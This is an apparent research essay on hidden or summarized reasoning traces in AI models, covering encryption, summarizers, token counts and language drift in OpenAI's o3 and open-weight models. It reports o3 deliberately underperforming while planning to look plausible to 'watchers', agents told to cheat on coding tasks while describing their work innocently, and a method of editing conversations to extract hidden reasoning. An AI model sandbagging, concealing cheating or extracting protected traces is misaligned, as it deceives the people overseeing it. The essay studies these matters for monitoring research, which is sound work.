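Customers receive the full trace only in encrypted form, in the "signature" field. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, this field held a cryptographic token that let the server verify that Claude had written the block. From Claude 4 onwards, the field is much longer because it contains the whole trace.

When the customer's program sends the block back in the next turn, Anthropic's server decrypts the field and gives the model its original reasoning. If the customer writes text into an empty visible thinking field, the server ignores that text.

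Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a weakness in this arrangement. The customer can't read the block but the model can, so a customer who edited the earlier part of the conversation could get Claude to print the decrypted reasoning. For Anthropic's newer models, the API therefore checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages. If something has changed, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. The check first applied to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. It covers every API account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date to 9 November.

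On several of the newest models, a block also works only in the account that created it or in a linked account. Anthropic says this is for privacy, because a leaked transcript might otherwise expose private information in the hidden reasoning. The rule also stops people from moving blocks to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

Many customers therefore already have encrypted copies of Claude's raw traces, which they cannot read. Those who saved complete responses from several models to the same prompts have the material for a comparison. Anthropic could, in principle, decrypt these traces and return only word counts or legibility scores, if it can still decrypt old blocks.

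#### Requests for the reasoning itself

A researcher might try to avoid the hidden field by asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer. Beginning with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has blocked some such requests and labelled the refusals "reasoning_extraction". Its developer notes at the time linked the label to terms of service that restrict reverse engineering and the copying of model outputs.

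Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, in a copy from 24 November 2026, lists prompts that commonly cause such a refusal. They include requests for the verbatim reasoning or a running log of it, and templates with a scratchpad section for the model to fill in before it answers. Researchers have long used scratchpads like this to study how models reason, so the filter could affect experiments unrelated to copying Claude. Developers may still ask the model to explain an answer briefly, give its evidence or recount what it did.

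Anthropic charges for these refusals even if the model produced no output, to discourage people from trying at scale. It reports few false positives in this category. The rate may be low across all its customers, but false positives could still be a nuisance for the small group who study reasoning. In any case, text that a model writes on request in its answer would be a poor substitute for the trace, because the prompt indicates that the text is for a reader, and training on the quality of answers has shaped how the model writes for readers.

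### The offer of full traces through sales

When Anthropic introduced summaries in May 2025, it told customers who needed raw traces for "advanced prompt engineering" to contact its sales team about a new Developer Mode. Its developer guides repeated the offer in plainer terms, for "rare cases", in June and October 2025 and April 2026. In January 2026, Amazon's guide referred customers to their account team for the same purpose.

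Anthropic stopped advertising full access between late April and late November 2026. The offer is missing from a September copy of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic had by then moved most of its explanation of thinking output to another page. That page did not include the offer in November either, and on it Anthropic stated without exception that customers never see the raw trace. Anthropic may still grant full access privately to some customers, but researchers can no longer rely on a published offer.

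It is also unclear how useful the offer was to researchers. Anthropic meant it for people improving prompts, and its wording did not promise that they could publish what they saw. Still, it was the only advertised way to get complete raw traces from Claude 4 models. Now that it is gone, outsiders depend on special arrangements such as Anthropic's plans for independent evaluators.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

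Since June 2025, Anthropic's developer guides have justified summaries by saying that they keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". For more than a year, the guides did not specify the kind of misuse. The February 2025 post raised concerns about jailbreaks, which would fit the phrase, and the statement about "better securing our models" could mean several things.

Anthropic gives its fullest explanation in its 2026 article on preserved thinking, where it says it encrypts thinking blocks to prevent distillation. It says some companies use thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's output, especially its thinking, and train their own models on it. Those models may then gain abilities such as skill at cyber attacks without Claude's safeguards. OpenAI made a similar argument in November 2026. Copied models also compete with Anthropic's own, a commercial concern that its article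 mentions less.

The wish to prevent distillation explains the later measures well. Checks on edited conversations, blocks tied to one account and refusals to repeat the reasoning all make it harder to collect traces in bulk, and Anthropic wouldn't need them if it only wanted a tidier display. The argument about speed is enough to explain why blocks are empty by default, which preventing distillation does not explain because any customer can still switch summaries on.

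On LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety post, one commenter asked whether heavy reinforcement learning makes traces strange, or whether Anthropic had some other reason for no longer showing them. Another was struck by how much more legible the visible Claude traces were than those from DeepSeek and OpenAI, and wondered whether Anthropic trained its models differently, perhaps with less reinforcement learning. A third thought that keeping traces normal would reduce capability somewhat, and that also training them not to show bad behaviour would make them less useful for monitoring.

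There is some reason to doubt that Anthropic was hiding strange text in 2025. Anthropic said it still showed most Claude 4 traces in full, and it offered the rest to customers who asked. A company embarrassed by its traces would be unlikely to do either. But Anthropic summarized the long traces, where strange language seems most likely, and a company can use contracts to limit what paying customers do with embarrassing material.

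Anthropic's treatment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is consistent with both explanations. Its guide still described that model's traces as fully visible in April 2026, almost a year after the summaries began, so the company had no objection to raw traces as such and must have seen some difference in the newer models. Newer models are more valuable to copy, and they may also have had more of the training that can make traces drift.

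No public evidence settles whether Anthropic hid the reasoning traces because their language had drifted. Anthropic has published some findings about the legibility of its models' reasoning, and comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 on the same hard problems would show whether the language had changed when Anthropic introduced summaries. Finding no change would greatly weaken the suspicion that drift was the reason. A change would not confirm it, because Anthropic might still have hidden the traces only to stop others from copying them.

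## What a summary removes and what outsiders can still measure

A summary can accurately describe how a model solved a problem and still be nearly useless for studying that model's language, because another model chose the words. Outsiders have only these summaries, the final answers, and a few figures such as the number of tokens billed.

### How summarizing erases drift

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of Claude's thinking. They don't need to preserve the wording. Suppose a reasoning model has started calling any promising approach an "anchor", and writes "anchor dead, go mod 7". A good summarizer would write something like "That approach failed, so I tried working modulo 7", which keeps the idea but removes the odd use of "anchor" and the missing grammar.

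The summarizer also leaves things out. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that hidden traces were more detailed than the summaries customers receive.

An example with invented figures shows what this does to the frequency ratio. A model writes a 10,000-token trace and uses "anchor" 40 times in its private sense. In human solutions to similar problems, the word occurs 20 times per million tokens.

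Trace: 40 ÷ 10,000 = 4,000 per million, so the ratio is 4,000 ÷ 20 = 200

The customer receives a 2,000-token summary that never uses the word.

Summary: 0 ÷ 2,000 = 0 per million, so the ratio is 0 ÷ 20 = 0

The summary contains no uses of a word that the model overuses 200-fold. This wouldn't look suspicious, because 2,000 tokens of ordinary text would contain the word only 0.04 times on average. Collecting more summaries would make the result more misleading. Ordinary text of the same length as 100 summaries would contain about four uses, so a researcher who found none might conclude that the model avoids the word.

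Most of the damage in this example comes from the rewriting. If the summarizer had copied a random fifth of the sentences unchanged, the extract would contain about eight uses of "anchor" in 2,000 tokens, and the ratio would still be about 200. Cutting alone would mainly hide rare signs of drift, since a single garbled sentence would have a one in five chance of being kept. But real summarizers choose what to cut, presumably keeping the steps that lead to the answer and dropping false starts, along with any odd language in them.

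Some drift could still reach the summary, for instance if the summarizer treated an odd word as a technical term and copied it. An odd word that keeps appearing in one model's summaries is therefore worth following up, though it could also come from the summarizer itself.

### When the summarizer changes

Summaries can also lead a researcher to report drift that never happened. Suppose that in March a developer's summarizer writes full sentences, with "the" making up 60 of every 1,000 words. In June the developer tells it to be brief, and the figure falls to 20, though the reasoning model hasn't changed. A researcher who collected summaries in both months would see articles becoming rarer, which is one of the changes people expect from heavy reinforcement learning. Anthropic, for example, has reserved the right to make such a change to its summarizer.

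A researcher can partly guard against mistaking a change in the summarizer for a change in the model by continuing to send the same prompts to an old model. If the old model's summaries change style at the same time as the new model's, the summarizer is the likely cause. This control fails if the two models have different summarizers, as some of OpenAI's models do.

Outsiders can also use billing data to detect changes to the summarizer. Customers pay for the full trace, so dividing the length of the summary by the number of billed reasoning tokens shows how much the summarizer shortens the trace. If that ratio fell from 20% to 10% overnight for an old model on unchanged prompts, the developer would almost certainly have changed the summarizer. This method wouldn't detect a change in style that left the length the same.

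### Summaries that researchers label as raw

Both errors become more likely when researchers don't know they are reading summaries. Recent papers disagree about whether the text in Claude's thinking blocks is raw, and some of the disagreement disappears once the model and date are specified.

In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) surveyed 55 reasoning models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. They recorded whether each model returned its raw trace, a summary, an encrypted block or nothing. By their count, 35 models returned the raw trace, namely the open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude, while OpenAI's and xAI's models returned summaries with encrypted blocks.

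In the experiment that accompanies the survey, Shiromani and Richter used a model that they call only "claude-opus". Anthropic's guides have described the thinking text of Opus models as summaries since Claude Opus 4, so the label "raw" may be wrong here, though it would be right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A survey that used easy test questions could still have received a few raw traces if Anthropic did not summarize short ones, but it would be unsafe to assume from these that long traces on hard problems were also raw.

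The label may come from the name of a field. Shiromani and Richter identify raw traces with a field called "reasoning.text", but that name doesn't show which model wrote the text. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in reasoning, has a similar problem. Its table of what six major providers showed in March 2026 lists Claude Opus 4 as giving raw reasoning through the API and a summary in the app. The researchers define raw reasoning as a model-generated trace in a field, such as "thinking", that a developer's program can read. Claude's summaries are also model-generated and arrive in a field called "thinking". The entry is defensible if the definition is about access, but it would mislead anyone looking for verbatim text.

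*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a paper on regulating AI systems after training, probably contains a different mix-up. An appendix lists "enabled", with full text, as one of Claude's display modes, citing documentation that Ansari consulted on 22 May 2026. In the guide that Anthropic published a month earlier, the display values were "summarized" and "omitted", and "enabled" belonged to a separate setting that switches thinking on. The November guide also keeps the two settings separate. Unless Anthropic briefly documented a full-text mode in May, Ansari seems to have confused them.

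These labels matter most when a study compares companies. For *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), researchers stored what they call internal reasoning traces from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's R1. Claude and Gemini return summaries, according to their developers' documentation. This may matter little for a study of strategy, but anyone who reused the traces to compare the models' language would have raw text from R1 and only summaries from the other two. R1 would then probably look like the model whose language had drifted.

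*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) classes the text from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as summaries and the text from R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking as raw traces. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports summarized text from three Claude 4.5 models and full raw traces from xAI's Grok 3 Mini, although Shiromani and Richter found only summaries and encrypted blocks from xAI. Both reports could be correct, because a company can treat its models differently. Labeling a whole model family's traces as raw or summarized is therefore risky, and a study should give the exact version, the date, the display setting and the service that carried the request.

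### What summaries are good for

Whether a summary is good enough depends on the question. For a company that wants to monitor its own use of Claude, the summary is the only readable account of the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* makes this point about its own monitor, which read the same text any customer's monitor would. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* can check the steps of a summary for mistakes, though in less detail than it could check a trace.

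In a small comparison, Shiromani and Richter told three models to cheat on coding tasks and describe their work innocently. A monitor then scored each run for suspicion from 0 to 1, reading either the agent's visible comments or its separate thinking text. In 14 of the runs that had thinking text, the visible comments scored below 0.5. When the monitor read the thinking text instead, it scored eight of those 14 at 0.5 or more. The eight were three of the five runs whose thinking text the researchers class as raw and five of the nine with summaries from GPT-5.4.

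The monitor's similar results on summaries and "raw" traces can't support a comparison, because only one of the five "raw" cases, from DeepSeek, certainly had a raw trace. The monitor caught that case. The other four came from Claude Opus and were probably summaries too. The results still suggest that summaries contain incriminating material that agents leave out of their visible comments. In another test, the researchers had a different model rewrite the visible comments to look more innocent. On six of GPT-5.4's hardest cases, using a lower threshold of 0.3, the monitor caught one from the rewritten comments and all six from the summaries.

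In *How Much Does a Reasoning Summary Reveal?*, Algaba, Carlon and colleagues (2026) studied a different use of summaries, predicting whether a model's answer is correct. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) report in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that the extra value of summaries and traces varied substantially with whether the reader could see the question and how capable the reader was. This makes sense because a strong reader who can see the question may be able to solve it without help. Yeadon and colleagues add that such predictions may partly reflect how hard each question looks. There is no single figure for how much a summary preserves, even for tasks unrelated to wording.

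Some researchers decline to score summaries. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Under three prompt settings, 50%, 20% and 7% of the summaries were empty. The researchers scored only the final answers because they considered a summary a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest with "nothing reliable to score".

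### Token counts and response times

In the same study, OpenAI billed an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens per case, compared with 1,000 to 1,300 tokens of visible output. Outsiders could tell from these counts that the models had reasoned at length even when the summary was empty. The prompt that produced the most reasoning used a higher effort level, which accounts for part of the difference.

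A token count is an ambiguous sign of drift. If a new version of a model solves the same problems with 6,000 reasoning tokens instead of 10,000, it may have dropped its articles and verbs, found a shorter solution, or stopped checking its work. A new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, could also lower the count without any change in the words. A model's language can also drift while the length of its reasoning stays the same. Sullivan and Koller's small model wrote "the cost of the dog" to mean the cost of grooming it, and the phrase was the usual length for that model.

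A sudden drop is still a reason to look further if the prompts and effort level have stayed the same. Outsiders can track this with few resources, which might help them decide which models to ask developers about.

The counts aren't always reliable either. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models that give way when users disagree with them, used returned token counts as extra evidence of whether a model was reasoning out of sight. Some models omitted the counts. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, 892 replies to arithmetic questions stopped at the length limit with reported counts of 3 to 4,408 output tokens, though a three-token reply shouldn't reach the limit. The study could not rule out hidden computation in those requests and left the affected results out of its headline figures.

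Response times contain even less information. At 100 tokens per second, a 10,000-token trace takes 100 seconds whether it is in textbook English or private shorthand, and the speed varies with the hardware and the number of other customers. The wait for the first visible word is an even worse measure, because with Claude it also depends on whether the customer asked for summaries. Timing is perhaps most useful as a rough check on token counts. If a reply supposedly took three tokens but arrived after a minute, probably the count is wrong or the server was busy.

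### Odd language in final answers

The final answer is normally the only text that customers receive in the model's own words. If a model's private vocabulary or broken grammar spread into its answers, anyone could collect examples and compare them across model versions.

Answers are a limited substitute for traces because they are a different kind of writing. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorts the steps in traces and answers by the type of thinking involved, such as remembering a fact, applying a method or evaluating a result. Evaluating accounts for 18.8% of the steps in traces but only 5.4% in answers, and nearly three quarters of the steps in answers are remembering or applying. If a model's odd language appears mostly when it evaluates its own work, little of it will appear in answers. Developers also train models to give answers that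 please readers, which should remove much of what readers would find strange.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of open-weight models, gives some idea of how much an answer can omit. Researchers gave the models misleading hints and checked whether the traces and answers acknowledged the hints' influence. When the trace contained an acknowledgement, the answer omitted it 55.4% of the time. For two of the models, including gpt-oss-120b, the figure was above 90%. Only 0.5% of cases had an acknowledgement in the answer alone.

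That study concerns what models disclose, and vocabulary may not follow the same pattern. If it does, an odd word in the answers would be decent evidence that the traces contain it too, but its absence from the answers would be very weak evidence that the traces lack it. Researchers could check this on open-weight models by counting the same words in the traces and the answers.

Some strange text in answers has a more mundane cause. Anthropic warns that when thinking is switched off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally includes internal formatting tags in its visible output or writes a tool call as ordinary text. Researchers should exclude these faults before counting anything.

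Occasionally an answer contains what looks like a whole reasoning trace. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tested models on writing computer-checked proofs about programs, with reasoning switched off. It excluded Claude Opus 4.7 because the model, without being asked, put a thinking marker in its visible output and then reasoned at length. One example printed in the paper omits about 960 lines of this text. The researchers thought it was genuine reasoning rather than a summary because it contained first-person hedging, false starts and self-corrections between failed proofs.

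Text like this is useful because the words should be Claude's own, since Anthropic summarizes Claude's thinking blocks but not its answers. But it can't replace the hidden traces, because Claude wrote it with its normal reasoning mode off, in a place where it usually writes for readers, and may write differently when reasoning is on. Measuring drift would also require similar text from an earlier or later Claude model working on the same proofs.

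## Unusual vocabulary in OpenAI's o3, seen through outside evaluators' access

The best-known case of language drift in a closed model became public because OpenAI let outside researchers read reasoning traces that its customers could not see. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., September 2025) reported that o3's raw traces used words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "watchers" in non-standard ways. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate).

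The researchers were studying deception, and the unusual vocabulary was a side issue. In one test, a model answers questions after learning that a score above a certain level will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose, known as sandbagging. In another, it faces an impossible coding task and may falsely claim to have finished. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed deliberately, so the researchers had to read its reasoning.

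The outside evaluators could read traces from the production version of o3 and from a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before OpenAI gave o3 any safety training. Checkpoints from that stretch let them see the vocabulary change.

### How often o3 used the words

To find unusual words, the researchers divided how often o3 used each word by how often it appears in general web text, then picked out the extreme outliers. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn gives two of these ratios for "marinade", 8,344 on science questions and 6,943 on alignment tests. *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, gives a ratio as high as 60,000 for "overshadow".

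Web text is a poor reference for technical reasoning, so a modestly higher rate of "disclaim" in a test about rules would mean little. But the subject matter can't explain why o3 used "marinade" thousands of times as often on science questions as the word appears in web text, which includes recipes.

The ratios don't measure how much of a trace the odd words take up. If "marinade" appears once per million words on the web, a ratio of 8,344 means about eight uses per thousand words of trace. If it appears once per ten million, the same ratio means less than one use per thousand. Because o3 sometimes wrote the same few words ten or more times in a row, a small number of looping traces could also account for much of the total. The share of traces that contain a word at least once would help distinguish a widespread habit from an occasional breakdown.

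One participant in *The Unintelligibility is Ours* suspected that the published examples were extremely cherry-picked, perhaps one trace in a thousand. After seeing the ratios, this person withdrew the claim and accepted that the words were very common, but still thought the examples people had seen were selected. A contributor to the paper replied that it almost always paired hand-picked examples with randomly selected ones. The frequency of the words is therefore well established, but how a typical o3 trace reads is less certain, since most public discussion has been about the strangest excerpts.

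### What the words might mean

In some traces, the meaning of an unusual word is clear from the context. While planning to give poor predictions on purpose, o3 wrote that it wanted "to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests". Here "watchers" means whoever might be checking its work. An English speaker would probably have chosen another word, but would easily understand this one.

Other passages have no meaning that anyone has found. One reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then continues to loop.

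A third trace that 1a3orn quotes contains both kinds of text. The model reasons, in broken but readable English, about whether others can tell that it answered incorrectly on purpose. It then repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times and writes "Ok I'm going insane". It recovers and, in the next lines, states that it withheld its ability, so a monitor that ignored the loop could still have caught the sandbagging.

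In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the more readable words "watchers", "scoreboard", "aggregator" and "reward" across checkpoints in five of the tests. They recorded how often each word referred to something outside the test's fictional scenario, such as a hidden process that grades the model. o3 rarely used these words early in the capabilities training. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to outside oversight.

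This is the best evidence of drift in the case, because it compares one model with its own earlier versions on the same tests. But part of the trend could have a more ordinary explanation. Over the same period, o3 reasoned more about how someone might grade or monitor it, and a model that discusses its overseers more will use words for them more often. "Reward", the standard technical term for what o3 was discussing, followed the same pattern. The sign of drift is that o3 chose "watchers" or "aggregator" where a person would more likely write "evaluators" or "the grading script". Counting every term o3 used for its overseers at each checkpoint would show whether the unusual terms had displaced the normal ones.

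Another word with a stretched meaning is "Redwood", apparently from the name of Redwood Research. In the five tests o3 wrote it more often than "OpenAI", at up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens in the most affected test. Its uses generally had something to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. (METR noticed a similar habit in GPT-5.)

OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to spot words like "watchers". A reader immediately notices "marinade" in a chemistry problem, but "scoreboard" looks normal in a passage about scores, even if the model isn't referring to any scoreboard in the scenario. The obvious oddities may therefore be less dangerous, since a monitor that reads "aggregator" as a piece of software in the scenario could miss that the model is thinking about its own grader.

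There is decent evidence that "watchers" and related words shifted in meaning. The data on "marinade" show only that o3 used it extraordinarily often, so the word could have a private meaning or no meaning at all.

### Explanations for the strange words

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange language in traces and says what one would expect to see if each were operating. Several could operate at once.

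| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The odd words form a more efficient language | Accuracy falls sharply if someone removes them |
| They are by-products of successful attempts | Accuracy falls slightly or not at all |
| They push stale reasoning out of the way | They come in long runs, and accuracy falls somewhat |
| The model is hiding its reasoning from people | They are more common where people are likely to check |
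| The language is wandering at random | Penalising them costs no accuracy |
| Two learned habits conflict | They appear on unusual questions and don't increase much with training |

The frequency of "marinade" is evidence against deliberate hiding. If o3 used the word to conceal its reasoning, it should appear more often in the alignment tests, where concealment might help, but it was about 20% more common on the science questions. This is only one word, and a model could in principle hide its reasoning everywhere out of habit, but there is no positive evidence of that.

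The by-product explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards everything in a successful attempt, including parts that contributed nothing. If o3 repeated a word after a good piece of reasoning, training could make both more frequent. In the comments, Jose, who studied illegible traces in open models, favoured a variant in which the strange words carry no reasoning but the model has come to rely on them slightly, so removing them would do some harm. Schoen strongly agreed, and said this matched his intuition after reading "way too many" of the traces. Although this is only an intuition, it deserves some weight because few people have read as many.

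The direct test would be to delete the odd words from a trace, let o3 continue from the edited version, and see whether its answers get worse. Customers can't do this without access to the trace. The researchers did not see the vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so outsiders could not run the test there instead.

A later finding complicates most of these explanations. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* attributes repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" almost entirely to the safety training that followed the capabilities training. Traces from before that stage were much less repetitive but already contained new terms and shifted meanings. If this is right, outcome-based reinforcement learning produced these subtler changes in o3's language, while safety training produced most of the gibberish that made the case famous.

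This surprised the contributor, who said that the safety training included supervised fine-tuning applied directly to the traces. Such training should limit drift. Perhaps the example traces already contained some of the odd words and copying them strengthened the habit, but this is a guess. The contributor's account also fits poorly with OpenAI's statement in 2024 that it could not train policy compliance into the trace.

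The public can read only a few example traces from before the safety training. Another participant who read them agreed that they lacked the loops, but found them substantially harder to follow than traces from any other model the participant had worked with.

### Later OpenAI models

Excerpts that METR released from the traces of two later models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also include "marinade" and "illusions", as a participant in *The Unintelligibility is Ours* pointed out. Two published traces from GPT-5.2 contain none of o3's odd words, though the same participant thought the style still resembled o3's. Two traces are far too few to show that GPT-5.2 had stopped using those words.

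GPT-5 and o3 may share this vocabulary because OpenAI trained GPT-5 on reasoning from o3, or because it started both from the same base model. Participants in the discussion considered both explanations plausible, but had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's training. If either is correct, the appearance of "marinade" in several OpenAI models would not count as several independent cases of drift.

Apollo also found that GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, often used non-English words in its reasoning, according to the model's system card. Text in non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of its reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, that is about 55 tokens instead of one or two.

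Apollo said that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, so a reader who knew both languages could presumably follow much of the text. The foreign words were also more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Counting words in non-Latin scripts is easy, but it misses switches into languages such as Spanish or French, as well as odd uses of English words such as "marinade". Someone who tracked only the unusual words that were common in o3's reasoning might have concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex's language had returned to normal.

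OpenAI did not go on to publish this figure regularly. Apollo's section of the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers sabotage, sandbagging and the model's awareness of being tested, but it gives no figure for foreign script and doesn't comment on vocabulary. The model's language may have improved, or Apollo may have had other priorities.

In the 2026 discussion, the contributor to the paper said the traces of newer GPT-5-type models were much closer to polished assistant prose, and suspected from this that OpenAI had trained the traces directly. Another participant expected OpenAI to get rid of o3's style anyway, because it seemed inefficient. More readable traces would be consistent with either explanation, but only the second would be clearly good news, because training traces for appearance carries risks.

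### What the access allowed

This study did better on most of the five requirements set out earlier than outsiders normally can. The researchers had verbatim text, and could be confident it was verbatim because they were working with the developer. They had traces from hard science questions as well as from the alignment tests, and could run the same tests on successive checkpoints.

The checkpoints cover one stretch of training in one model. The published ratios for "marinade" and "overshadow" compare o3 with the web, so they don't show when o3 acquired those words. OpenAI changed the kind of training between the last capabilities checkpoint and the production model, so comparing the two can suggest that safety training caused the loops but can't identify which part of it did.

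The study met the publication requirement least well. The researchers could publish word ratios, excerpts and some longer transcripts, which is much more than the public usually gets, but they did not release all the traces. Outsiders have argued at length about the excerpts, but they can't recalculate the word ratios with a better reference text or check how many traces contain a loop. Nobody outside the arrangement with OpenAI can rerun the study, as someone did for R1.

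A reader who saw only ChatGPT's summaries would probably not have noticed the unusual vocabulary. A good summary of the trace about watchers would keep the most alarming part, the plan to underperform, but would probably drop the word "watchers". A summarizer would most likely skip the passage about illusions and marinade because it contains little to summarize.

### One case from one developer

Davies and Bearman cite Schoen and colleagues as evidence that traces may become illegible. The paper by Schoen and colleagues supports that claim, but it cannot show how often this happens. OpenAI and Apollo did not choose o3 at random from all reasoning models, and outside evaluators have had less chance to find unusual vocabulary in models from developers that have allowed less access. The later OpenAI models add little evidence of how common the problem is, since their vocabulary may come from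 o3.

Participants in *The Unintelligibility is Ours* disagreed about whether o3 is typical. One had read traces from many model families, including models more capable than o3, and had seen nothing as unintelligible outside OpenAI. On this view, o3's language was an accident of how OpenAI trained it. The contributor to the paper thought that outcome-based training produces some shift in meaning by default, and that other developers' traces may look normal because those developers trained their models to write that way.

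The first participant raised a good objection to this. If illegible traces count as evidence of drift by default, and legible ones count only as evidence that a developer must have intervened, no trace could ever count against the theory. But developers sometimes train traces, directly or by accident, and usually don't disclose enough for anyone to rule it out. An outsider can't tell from a readable trace whether reinforcement learning leaves language unchanged without knowing what else the developer did to the trace.

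## Open-weight models as a substitute for closed ones

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by studying models whose training is public. They can run open-weight models and read the raw traces, or train small models themselves, choosing what the training rewards and saving checkpoints whenever they like. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* used open models as a second choice. It aimed to explain the strange passages in OpenAI's hidden traces, but could only look for something similar in other models. How well this works depends on how much one developer's model reveals about another's.

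### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the cost of keeping to one language

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the nearest thing to a public test of outcome-based reinforcement learning on a large model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek took a base model (one that had learned only to continue text), skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded it equally for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right pair of tags. The reward did not depend on the wording between the tags. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

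The traces also became hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, especially those two. DeepSeek also saw a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait" as the model began to review its own steps. A frequency ratio would flag "wait" as a sign of drift, although the word kept its ordinary meaning and the model just had more reason to use it.

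DeepSeek's training included a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. But DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow a change in language without limiting how far the language eventually drifted.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. It also added a reward for language consistency:

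language reward = (words in the target language) ÷ (all words in the trace)

DeepSeek scored each trace by the share of its words that were in the target language, so an English trace of 1,000 words with 40 Chinese words would get 0.96. It added this score to the rest of the reward and reported that performance got slightly worse, which it accepted because people prefer readable traces. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little.

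Sullivan and Koller, among others, cite this result as evidence that legibility reduces performance, but it concerns only one narrow kind of legibility. A trace full of "marinade" would get the full language reward, as would one that confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The result also doesn't show that R1-Zero had invented anything. As a participant in *The Unintelligibility is Ours* pointed out, a model that copied a bilingual mathematician's notes word for word would incur the same penalty, and might also do worse if it had to stop.

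DeepSeek never measured how much R1-Zero's language drifted or in which direction. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) set out to fill this gap with multilingual experiments that used the same training algorithm. Reasoning in other languages reverted to the language that dominated the model's pretraining, and performance in languages with little training data fell severely. At least for this kind of drift, someone could predict the direction from the training data.

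### Jose's scores and what they measured

Jose looked for illegible reasoning in finished open models. Jose tested R1 on the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, without the multiple-choice options. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o graded every trace, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ-32B (an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba), and about 3.3 for small models distilled from R1.

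*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports that R1's illegibility score fell by almost half when the test was rerun through a different hosting company. On the questions where the original traces had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% from the new host. Both hosts apparently ran the same compressed version of the model, so the original host had probably set it up incorrectly. Jose replied that this was convincing and that some of the original paper's claims lack good evidence. R1-Zero's score may have the same problem, but checking would be expensive because no company still offers the model through an API.

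The result for QwQ replicated better. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reran Jose's code and got traces that GPT-4o scored as at least as illegible as the originals. But GPT-4o marked down some text that made sense. QwQ often switched to Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and when another model translated a random sample of these passages, almost all of them made sense in context. Traces with 100 or more Chinese characters were still much more likely to get a bad score. Traces full of "wait" and "hmm", in which QwQ rechecked its reasoning and started again, also tended to score badly. Other grading models, given the same traces and instructions, scored them differently from GPT-4o. QwQ's score of 3.78 may therefore largely reflect bilingual reasoning and rechecking, neither of which would stop a monitor from understanding the traces.

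These doubts affect Jose's most striking finding, that accuracy fell heavily when models had to answer without the illegible parts of their traces. Later accounts disagree about which model was tested. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* says that Jose cut off QwQ's traces where they started to become illegible, while *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes the test as one on R1. If the model was R1, the faulty host may have affected the result. If it was QwQ, some of the missing text was probably good reasoning in Chinese, so a drop in accuracy would be expected.

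Editing a trace is also a flawed test, because the model must then continue from text unlike anything it would have written. Its accuracy could fall even if the deleted words were useless. The small-model researchers mention a better test, which is to train two copies of a base model, one on the original traces and one on the same traces without the gibberish. If the copies perform equally well, the gibberish contributed nothing.

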